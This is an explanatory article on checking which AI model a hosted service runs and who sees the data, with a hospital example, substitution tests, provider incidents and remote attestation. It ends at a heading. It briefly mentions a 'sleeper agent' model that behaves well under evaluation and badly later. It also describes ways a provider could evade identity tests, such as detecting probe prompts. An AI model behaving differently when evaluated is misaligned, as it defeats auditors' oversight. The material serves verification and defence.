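# Verifying the provenance, confidentiality and transparency of deployed AI models with trusted hardware

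## What users, developers and regulators need to know about a deployed model

Most people who use a large AI model never hold a copy of it. They send text through an app or their own software and get back an answer under a model's name. A deployed model in this sense is a service that runs on someone else's computers. Users cannot inspect those computers, so they have to trust what they are told about which model wrote the answer, how that model was made and who else read their question. Engineers have built methods for checking some of this from outside, many of which rely on special features of computer chips.

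A model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that a training program adjusts step by step until the model does well on its training data. A large model has billions of these numbers. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without permission. A programmer can read through source code and find a malicious instruction, but nobody can read through billions of numbers in the same way, and Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a developer can easily hide bad behaviour in the weights. Their project was a collaboration between the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, and Mithril Security, a startup that builds on secure hardware.

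Inference means running a model's trained weights on an input to get an output. The weights do not change during inference. For a language model, the input is the user's prompt, usually together with standing instructions (the "system prompt") that the user does not see. An ordinary server has to hold both the weights and the prompt in memory in readable form to run the model, so whoever controls the server can in principle read either.

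### The parties and what each takes on trust

The developer trains the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts companies as developers if they significantly extend an existing model, for instance by training it further. A developer knows better than anyone what went into the model, but once the weights run on another company's machines, the developer has to trust that company to load them unaltered and not to copy them.

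The operator runs the machines and may or may not be the developer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS alone controls, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. For certain models, however, AWS's *Data retention* page says the customer must accept a setting that lets AWS share prompts and answers with the developer. The operator sees more of a running service than anyone else, since it can inspect memory, disks and network traffic on an ordinary server, but it relies on the developer for information about how the weights were made.

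Users see only a model's name and its answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls the system behind the name a configuration. It consists of the weights, the system prompts, the tools and document searches connected to the model, the filters against misuse, the inference settings, the serving software and the hardware. Providers change these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o conspicuously agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and users could not determine which version they had.

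An auditor tests a model on behalf of people who cannot test it themselves. Auditors often see non-public material but still take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable models. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor works for a few weeks and accepts the company's statements largely at face value. At the second level and above, the auditor also verifies that the tested model is the one the company deploys. An audit that includes this check takes months, and they roughly estimate that it costs a million dollars or more.

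Regulators depend on what all the other parties report. In late December 2025 reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, but Ristea and Mavroudis observe that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, distinguishes the monitoring a regulator needs here to get an account of what happened from the verification it needs to have grounds for believing that account.

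### A hospital and a hosted model

In a hypothetical case where these parties are separate, a hospital wants a language model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. The model's developer has no data centre, so a cloud company runs the model. In March, an auditor spends three weeks testing the model, mainly for invented diagnoses and omitted drug allergies, and publishes a favourable report. In June, the hospital signs a contract in which the cloud company promises not to keep the notes, and starts sending several hundred of them a day.

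The hospital wants to know that the model reading its notes in June is the one the auditor tested in March, and that nobody at the cloud company can read the notes. The developer worries that a cloud employee could steal the weights. The auditor has signed a report on one particular model and will not notice if the service changes. If a letter leaves out a penicillin allergy and a patient is harmed, the health regulator will ask which model wrote the letter and under what instructions.

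The EU's AI Act has its own names for some of these parties. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The hospital would be a "deployer", since it uses the system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include importers and distributors as well, according to a table of its terms from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. In what follows, "operator" means whoever runs the machines.

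### Hashes, signatures and trusted execution environments

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one. The auditor can therefore print in its report the hash of the weights it tested, without revealing the weights, and anyone who later holds a weights file can check whether it is the same file. In the system described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a loader checks the downloaded weights and configuration files against a fixed list of expected hashes at start-up, and the serving software may load the model only if they match.

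A digital signature links a message to the holder of a private key, which is needed to produce the signature. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If the developer signs the hash of its weights, the hospital can check that the developer vouched for exactly that file. The signature doesn't show that the developer was right to vouch for it, and anyone who steals the private key can sign in the developer's name.

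Neither technique protects data while a computer is working on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, is designed to do this. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk he gave as director of an industry consortium for the technology, Mike Bursell describes a TEE as a set of chip features that typically encrypt data and decrypt it only on the chip, so that neither the operating system nor the administrators can read it. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, TEEs reduce how much users have to trust. Users must still trust the software inside the isolated area and the hardware under it, but not the host's operating system or the other layers that a cloud company normally supplies. However, an operator could lie about using a TEE, and Bursell notes that the customer wanted one because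 they did not trust the operator. Remote attestation, in which the chip signs a hash of what it has loaded, is meant to address this problem.

### Provenance, confidentiality and transparency

A model's provenance is the code, data and procedure that produced its weights, and who ran them. The *provenance* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is broader and covers the chronology of a system's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. For a model, the claim to prove is that weights with a particular hash came from particular code and data. Retraining generally can't test this claim because, as Aguirre and Millet explain, the same code and data can produce different weights on each run. A developer could therefore publish a false list of training data, and nobody could refute it by retraining. To address this, they developed AICert, a prototype that uses security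 hardware to help record a training run.

Confidentiality means that parties without permission, possibly including the operator, cannot read the prompts, outputs or weights. NIST's *confidentiality* entry quotes a definition from US law that likewise names both "personal privacy and proprietary information". Keeping user data secret protects the hospital and its patients, chiefly from the cloud company but also from the developer. Keeping the weights secret protects the developer from the cloud company and from its own customers. Only the user data needs protection from the operator when the developer is also the operator, and only the weights do when a customer runs a leased model on its own machines. In the hospital's case, both do. A claim of confidentiality is therefore incomplete unless it names the data protected and the parties kept out. It should also cover storage, transmission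 and processing. Encryption has long protected data in storage and transmission, but protecting it during processing is harder.

Transparency here means that an outsider can find out which model and configuration processed a given request. The word is usually broader, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk, *AI RMF 1.0*, applies it to information about a system in general, from design decisions and training data to who decided on deployment. Even in the narrow sense, the level of detail can vary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) identifies a model by its family and number of parameters, which would catch an operator that swaps in a cheaper model but not one that rewrites the system prompt. A description that covers the system prompt is more useful to the hospital, since a new instruction to keep letters short could be enough to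 make the model omit the allergy.

The phrase "a given request" is needed because the name of a hosted model can lead to different configurations in different circumstances. Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i leads to in circumstances c, such as a time, a user or a region. The name is stable over a range of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. If the names of hosted models were stable, one good check would be enough for all later requests. Because they aren't, evidence about a request in March reveals little about one in June.

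Each property can hold without the others. Suppose the developer signs its weights and publishes a truthful account of their training, and the cloud company serves exactly that file but logs every note the hospital sends. The hospital then has provenance and, with suitable evidence, transparency, but no confidentiality. Milder versions of this are common commercial practice. As of November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page says that AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some customers until the end of the year, and that AWS staff may review what its automatic classifiers flag. The customer knows the model's name and developer, and that the operator keeps the text.

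Suppose instead that the cloud company runs its serving software in a TEE, where nobody outside can read the notes, but the software loads whatever weights the company supplies that day. The hospital has privacy but doesn't know which model is writing its letters. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that companies increasingly release models for use over the internet without naming the vendor. A third combination is common among models that anyone can download. A hospital running one on its own computers can identify the exact file and still know almost nothing about the data used to train the model.

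This independence is limited, because to be sure of confidentiality the hospital must know something about the software that receives its notes, even if it can do without knowing the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who sends a medical question over a perfectly private channel to a program that forwards it to an insurance company. The channel's privacy does not protect the user in that case.

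Provenance, confidentiality and transparency do not by themselves make a model safe. A model that writes letters from medical notes could have a complete record of its origin, run where no one can read the notes, and come with proof of its exact configuration for every letter, yet still leave out a penicillin allergy. NIST similarly cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well under evaluation and badly later. Provenance would not make such a model harmless, but it would let an auditor search the training data for the cause.

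The properties can link a safety finding to the system it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis split a statement such as "this service rarely omits allergies" into two claims. The first is that someone tested a certain configuration and found the statement to be true, and the second is that later requests reach that same configuration. The auditor's skill bears only on the first claim. If requests reach a different configuration, the hospital can't learn anything about the letters it is getting from even a perfectly sound test.

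### The framing of November 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), its first joint project with Mithril Security, discusses the same three properties together. The two organisations said the AI safety debate had worked out what properties a safe AI should have, but argued that defining them was "not sufficient" because few technical means existed to guarantee them in a working service. Even if a well-meaning developer trained a model that met every safety requirement, no one could guarantee that it was the model in use, or detect a malicious operator serving a harmful one. They proposed cryptography and secure hardware as the remedy, and built a demonstration in which one party leases a model to another without exposing the weights.

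The technical means are less scarce now. That demonstration ran on Intel CPUs, and its makers conceded that performance was an obstacle to real use. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode for the H100, a chip built for large models, became generally available in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues list several companies that sell inference inside TEEs. However, *Beyond Training* finds that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, the main model services of two of the largest clouds, do not offer TEE-protected inference through their customer APIs. A hospital that rents its model through either service has to rely mainly on the provider's assurances about which model processes its notes and what happens to them afterwards.

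## Why a provider's statement does not establish which model runs or who sees the data

Suppose the cloud company in the hospital's case states in its documentation that the service runs the model the auditor tested, and that no employee reads customers' notes. Both claims may well be true. The hospital still has to ask whether it would notice if one of them were false. The argument that it would not has three premises:

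1. Users see only a service's outputs.
2. Many different configurations produce outputs that no affordable test can tell apart.
3. Providers can depart from their statements, whether through cost-cutting, error, a rogue employee, a change of policy or a court order.

If these premises hold, the hospital could read the same documentation and receive much the same letters whether or not the provider's claims were true, so the statement alone does not establish them. The argument is about what an outsider can know, not how often providers lie, so it would apply even if every provider were honest.

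The first two premises are easy to defend for confidentiality. A server returns the same letter whether or not it copies each note to a log, so test prompts cannot reveal who has read the notes. The premises are harder to defend for model identity, because different models tend to write different text. Since 2024, researchers have been studying how much they can learn about a model from its text.

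### What users can observe

Some providers return more than text, so the first premise is slightly too strong. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned some of these probabilities, while Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Because the probabilities are very sensitive to the model's weights, an auditor with a copy of the model can compare them with the copy's own, which is a much stronger check than reading the text. But this check requires access to the weights, and a provider can stop returning the probabilities at any time.

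The labels that providers attach to their answers are also just statements by the provider. OpenAI's older interface, for example, returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Even the steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o that developers treat as frozen, returned its most common fingerprint only 18.8% of the time. A customer therefore cannot use the field to confirm that the configuration in June is the same as it was in March. The counts do not show how often the weights changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field covers, and different hardware might be enough to alter it.

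Asking the model what it is is no more reliable. Cai and colleagues gave three models a system prompt claiming that they were Meta's Llama, and the models' answers about their identity were then correct much less often. Direct questions about size or numerical precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. People who use a chat app rather than a programming interface can check even less. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes them as usually having a fixed interface, no control over how the model samples its answers, and no access to logs.

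### Testing a model's identity from its text

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, and an auditor can't just look for a mismatch. Outputs can differ even without this randomness. When Cai and colleagues set several services to always choose the most likely token, the outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software. A useful test therefore has to compare two distributions of text and decide whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

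Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed such a test, called model equality testing, in 2024. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Call this count k. For answers x and x′ from the service and y and y′ from the trusted copy, the test computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

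where E is an average over pairs and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the service's answers agree with each other at 12 positions on average, the copy's answers also agree with each other at 12, and the two sets agree with one another at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, it should be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles the two sets together many times, splits them at random and recalculates. The test flags the service if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high.

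Cai and colleagues measured how often model equality testing detects quantisation, in which the provider stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory and computing time. On small models, the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantised version. It did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is also how often the test flags an honest service. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantised text from the original, although earlier work with the same setup had distinguished different model families about 98% of the time.

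Later tests are more sensitive, but they have also had to allow for differences between honest providers, which the 2024 method mostly left aside. Honest providers choose different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and all of these change the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) required a test to accept every one of 16 to 19 such legitimate configurations. Under that requirement, and with 200 test requests, model equality testing and a 2025 successor, the rank-based uniformity test, had no power to detect a provider that diverted 10% of requests.

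Their own method starts from how surprising each token is to the claimed model. For an answer of L tokens it computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Text that the claimed model wrote should score near zero. An honest provider's settings shift the scores of the whole batch together, so the method first removes the common shift by adjusting one parameter, the sampling temperature. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than a handful.

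With 200 requests and less than 16 US cents in charges per audit, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. For each of 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. This weakens the second premise, because crude substitution of an open model is now cheap to detect. But the method needs the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside the developer can apply it to a closed model. The test also caught at most 7% of cases in which the previous release of the Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the current one on long answers, even with a quarter of the requests diverted and 400 tests.

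Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test a service without needing model weights by asking it for random digits and strings. Each model's answers depart from randomness in a distinctive way, which a classifier can learn from labelled samples. Their method, IRIS, also estimates the share of requests that a service diverts to another model. It detected 30% diversion with an average power of 85%, but only for pairs of models whose answers differ enough. When they compared providers offering the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers as different, which they attribute to quantisation and low-level software. A hospital that got such a result would know that two services differ, but not whether either had failed to provide what it promised.

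A provider could also pass a test by recognising likely test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. A request for fifty random digits would be easy to single out because it looks nothing like a doctor's note. Tests that use ordinary prompts are harder to evade this way, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who knows a verifier's probes can tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did.

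Even unlimited testing cannot show whether a model's behaviour comes from its weights or from the software that serves it, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves. Let P(w) be the probability that a model gives to the next token w, and let Q(w) be any other distribution that gives probability only to tokens that P allows. Serving software can add log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the model's score for each token. The adjusted probability is then proportional to P(w) × Q(w)/P(w), which is Q(w). A different model that produces Q directly would look identical from outside. If the hospital's letters began to favour one company's drug, no amount of output would show whether the preference came from the weights or from a rule the operator had added. The proof does not suggest that any provider does this. The distinction may not matter to a user who cares only about behaviour, but it should matter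 to an auditor who has examined only the weights.

### How often rare deviations escape

All these tests look for a difference across a batch of answers. Suppose instead that an auditor had a perfect test, which recognised a deviation every time it met one. If a deviation affects a fraction f of requests and the auditor sends n requests at random, each misses the deviation with probability 1 − f, and all of them miss it with probability

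(1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so even with perfect tests the auditor would miss the deviation about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need about 3/f tests, here 30,000, and would have to repeat them whenever the configuration might have changed. A hospital that sends 300 notes a day would receive about eleven affected letters a year.

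Real tests miss some deviant answers. If a test recognises a deviant answer with probability d, the formula becomes (1 − fd)ⁿ. The formula also assumes that deviations are spread randomly across requests. If an operator treated just one customer differently, tests sent from other accounts would not detect it, however large n was.

### How providers depart from their statements

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. OpenAI does not offer its API in some countries, including China and Russia, and "shadow APIs" sell access there under the official model names without documenting where the answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models through three of the services, using a fingerprinting method that misidentified 3% of honest endpoints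 and missed 5% of substitutions in a controlled trial. Eleven of the 24 combinations of model and service failed the test. GPT-5 from two of the sellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run.

Cost-cutting is the obvious explanation for that case, though not for all eleven. Four of the failures matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which suggests careless routing or an error in the test. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet fingerprinting identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cause is unknown. A hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop, which a few dozen medical questions would have revealed.

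The record of these disreputable sellers is little evidence about large developers, but large developers can also make errors. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another fault occasionally made Thai or Chinese characters appear in answers to English prompts. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the episode contradicts that. But the service still differed from what Anthropic intended, and its own evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting.

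The figures give the chance that every test misses the fault, calculated with the formula from the misrouting rates that Anthropic published and, for comparison, from the example rate of one in 10,000.

| Share of requests affected | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Anthropic's own API, 5 August) | 45% | 0.03% | about 0 |
| 0.18% (Amazon Bedrock, at its peak) | 84% | 17% | about 0 |
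| 0.01% (the example above) | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0004% (upper limit for Google's Vertex AI) | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

The table overstates an auditor's chance of detecting the fault. Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so many affected answers would have looked normal. If a test recognised one affected answer in ten, 1,000 tests would miss the 0.8% fault about 45% of the time. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it tended to answer the follow-ups too. An auditor would therefore learn little more from a thousand follow-ups in one conversation than from a single request, and a customer routed to the wrong server could get much worse service than the averages suggest.

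A provider can also change its policy without breaking a promise. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping logs of the use of its Fable model for 30 days to detect complex attacks. By September some large customers had reacted, according to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, a syndicated story that relies on people familiar with the matter. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own models for internal work. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said that they do not train on customers' data by default.

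Courts can override a provider's policy too. OpenAI tells users that it permanently removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless the law or security requires it to keep them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The judge wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI objected and appealed but had to comply.

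OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue preserving the output logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains supplied by the publishers. OpenAI's stated policy was accurate because it made an exception for legal duties, but a user who deleted a chat that summer and assumed it would be gone within a month was wrong.

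Snooping by a rogue employee is the hardest case to document, because a careful employee leaves no public trace. A provider that promises its staff do not look at user data is predicting how each administrator will behave. Providers can reduce the number of people with access. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved chats. That restriction surely lowers the risk, but outsiders have only OpenAI's statement as evidence of it.

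### Contracts, certificates, reputation and liability

People often rely on statements they have not verified, usually with good reason. A patient does not test each tablet for its active ingredient, because the manufacturer has a licence and a reputation to lose and would face lawsuits if it cheated. Similarly, a cloud company that signs a contract with a hospital stands to lose money if its statement is false. Companies that expect to break such a contract should be less willing to sign it, so the signature is some evidence that the statement is true. The argument from premises concerns only the statement, and a defender of current practice can fairly reply that hospitals seldom have to rely on the statement alone.

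There is evidence that these safeguards work. OpenAI says the preservation order did not affect business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because the company never stores their prompts or answers. A contract that limits what a provider stores can therefore protect customers' data from courts as well as from the provider. Reputation also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large US utility cancelled its plan to test Fable after Anthropic refused a non-revocable zero-retention policy. Fear of losing such customers is probably one reason Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its faults.

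Penalties deter a provider only to the extent that it expects to be caught. If a deviation has a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. This is less of a problem for deliberate substitution by a large company, because diverting one request in 10,000 saves almost nothing, and diverting a third of them saves real money but is much easier to detect. The incentives are therefore strongest against the kind of cheating people tend to worry about most. But penalties work only if there is a company to penalize. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and four of the services had closed by the time the study appeared.

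Penalties are less effective against the other departures. Bugs are unintentional, and although the threat of a lawsuit can make a company test more carefully, it doesn't reveal what the tests missed. An employee who copies records is already acting against the employer's interests. A contract between two companies doesn't bind a court. Whether a policy change breaches a contract depends on the wording, and customers don't always know what they have agreed to. Tom's Hardware reports that the telecoms company C Spire has contracts that bar OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data but let both collect technical usage data, and that C Spire thinks neither has explained clearly what that includes.

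Certification audits fill part of this gap. An outside auditor can inspect access controls, interview staff and read logs that customers never see, and so can find weaknesses that testing outputs would not reveal. The certificate covers the period and systems the auditor examined. Ristea and Mavroudis note that outsiders cannot tell when a service changes, so they can only pay for a new audit on a fixed schedule or assume that any request may have reached an uncertified system.

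Establishing liability needs the most evidence. If a letter omits a penicillin allergy and the patient sues, the hospital may have a good claim against the cloud company for running a different model from the one in the contract. To win, the hospital has to show which model wrote that letter, and the records it would need are the cloud company's own logs, if the company kept them.

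## How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a server has loaded without relying on the provider's word. A chip in the server signs a record of that software, and the distant party checks the signature and compares the record with the software it expected. Suppose the cloud company runs the hospital's model in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The server has an AMD processor with the SEV-SNP feature and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's arithmetic. Before sending any notes, the hospital needs to know that the approved software is running on that server and that the hospital's connection ends there.

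### The key in the chip

AMD fuses secrets into each processor at the factory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer by staff of the vendor Confidential AI, explains that a small separate processor on the same chip derives a signing key from these secrets and from the version numbers of its firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip). The design keeps the secrets and the key away from software on the main processor, including the cloud company's. A firmware update gives the chip a new key, which someone who learned the old key could not calculate from it.

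A signature is useful only if the recipient knows whose key made it, so AMD issues certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular holder. AMD keeps a root key in secure hardware and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's key, and the chip's key signs the attestation report. The hospital's checking software verifies each signature from the root to the report and checks AMD's list of revoked certificates. The software needs its own stored copy of AMD's root public key, because if it downloaded the key every time, an attacker on the network could supply a false root key and certificates signed with it.

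The hospital's checks stop at the root of trust, so it can't verify that AMD guards its keys well or that the chip has no back door. Asad and colleagues say this replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, and they note that researchers have already extracted the secret from which the signing keys are derived on one older generation of chips.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware runs first and loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel loads the applications. In measured boot, each stage takes a hash of the next one before running it. It then adds this measurement to a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite, by the rule

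new = H(old || measurement),

where H is the hash function and || means that the second string follows directly after the first.

A toy hash with three digits shows how the rule behaves. Suppose H joins the old value and the measurement into a six-digit number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 000. If the firmware's measurement is 412, H divides 000412 and the new value is 412. If the kernel's measurement is 077, H divides 412077 and the next value is 316. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a server with an altered kernel, whose measurement is 541.

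| Stage | Approved server: measurement | Register | Altered server: measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 077 | 316 | 541 | 780 |
| Application | 835 | 786 | 835 | 184 |

Both servers run the same application, but the final values differ because the altered kernel changed the number that went into the last step. The order also matters, since measuring the kernel before the firmware would give 770. An attacker with the altered kernel could easily defeat the toy hash by finding an application whose measurement is 440, which would bring the register back to 786. AMD uses SHA-384, a hash with a 384-bit output, and nobody can feasibly find such a file for it. The altered kernel also can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the kernel ran.

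On AMD's chips, the separate security processor does the first part of this before the virtual machine starts. The cloud company's hypervisor, the software that creates and schedules virtual machines, hands over the initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the security processor hashes a record containing the result so far, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The final result, called the launch measurement, therefore depends on every measured byte, its place in memory and the order in which pages were loaded. In a typical launch, it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and its settings, a small file system used at startup and the processor's initial state.

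The launch measurement doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or network. This normally includes the model's weights, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes. To cover what loads later, designers put the next check inside the software that the chip has measured. The kernel can contain a hash that covers the main file system and reject any block that doesn't match. A loader on that file system can contain the hash of the approved weights and reject all others, as the loader in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* does. If the loader accepts only the weights file whose hash appears in the auditor's March report, the launch measurement covers the weights indirectly.

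Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a cluster in which each virtual machine runs many containers, which are packaged applications that start after the machine launches. The launch measurement doesn't cover these containers, so two of them on the same machine would present identical attestation reports while running different programs. With that measurement alone, any container could have fetched secrets meant for another, so the company had to construct a separate identity for each workload.

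### The request, the report and the release of a key

A report that the chip signed last month still has a valid signature today. The cloud company could save a report, change the software and send the old report to anyone who asked. To prevent this, the hospital's checking software sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the security processor in a 64-byte field, which the processor includes in the signed report. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposed attestation protocol that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), states the general requirement that the checker accept only evidence the chip generated in response to the current request.

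The returned report is about a kilobyte long and contains the launch measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions, a chip identifier and several settings. A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD processor produced these values, so the hospital's software still has to compare them with what it expects. The nonce must be the one it sent, and the launch measurement must equal the reference value. The settings must show that nobody can attach a debugger to the virtual machine, since a debugger would expose its memory. The firmware must be recent enough to be free of known flaws, because the operator may be able to run an older version that AMD still permits.

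If all of this is in order, the hospital sends its notes. The developer can make the same check to guard against theft of the weights. It gives the cloud company only an encrypted copy and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a service that releases keys under a policy the developer has written. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the virtual machine requests the key, receives a nonce, and returns evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software. The broker compares this evidence with the reference values and, if everything matches, sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and only afterward starts to accept requests. Nvidia lists stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates among the grounds for refusal.

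The cloud company stores the encrypted file and can start any software it likes, but only the approved program can get the key. According to Confidential AI, even that program gets no key if someone starts it with different settings. An altered virtual machine can normally start and run for a while before anyone examines its report, but without the key it has no weights to serve. AMD also has an optional feature that lets the owner sign the expected measurement in advance, so that the security processor blocks any launch that doesn't match.

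### What a TPM, a confidential virtual machine and a GPU each measure

Extending a register is an older technique than confidential virtual machines. A TPM is a security component that keeps several such registers and signs their values on request. It can record the start-up of the whole physical machine, including the operator's own system software. However, it does not encrypt memory, so even if a server's TPM record were perfect, an administrator could still read the notes.

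| Component | What it measures | What it omits | Does it keep memory from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, boot loader and kernel of the physical machine, and whatever that software goes on to record | Programs that no earlier stage recorded | No |
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial contents and settings | The operator's system software, and files loaded later unless measured software checks them | Yes |
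| GPU | Its own firmware and driver, and whether debugging is off and confidential mode is on | The serving software on the CPU, and which model it loads | Yes, in confidential mode |

Systems often combine these. A confidential virtual machine can contain a virtual TPM, a software version that supplies registers for the later stages of start-up. TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, has one register for the initial image and four more that software can extend while the machine runs.

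The GPU needs its own report because it does most of the computation on the hospital's notes. If the hospital checked only the CPU, the approved software might pass the notes to a GPU with its protections switched off. A GPU report alone would be no better, since any software might be sending data to that GPU. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and its attestation service checks both the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements against a list of known good values. Software inside the virtual machine collects both sets of evidence after receiving one nonce. The nonce shows that both are fresh, but it doesn't show that this GPU is attached to this virtual machine. The hospital depends on the measured software for that assurance. This software sets up the encrypted link to the GPU and must refuse to use any GPU that fails the check.

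### Attester, verifier and relying party

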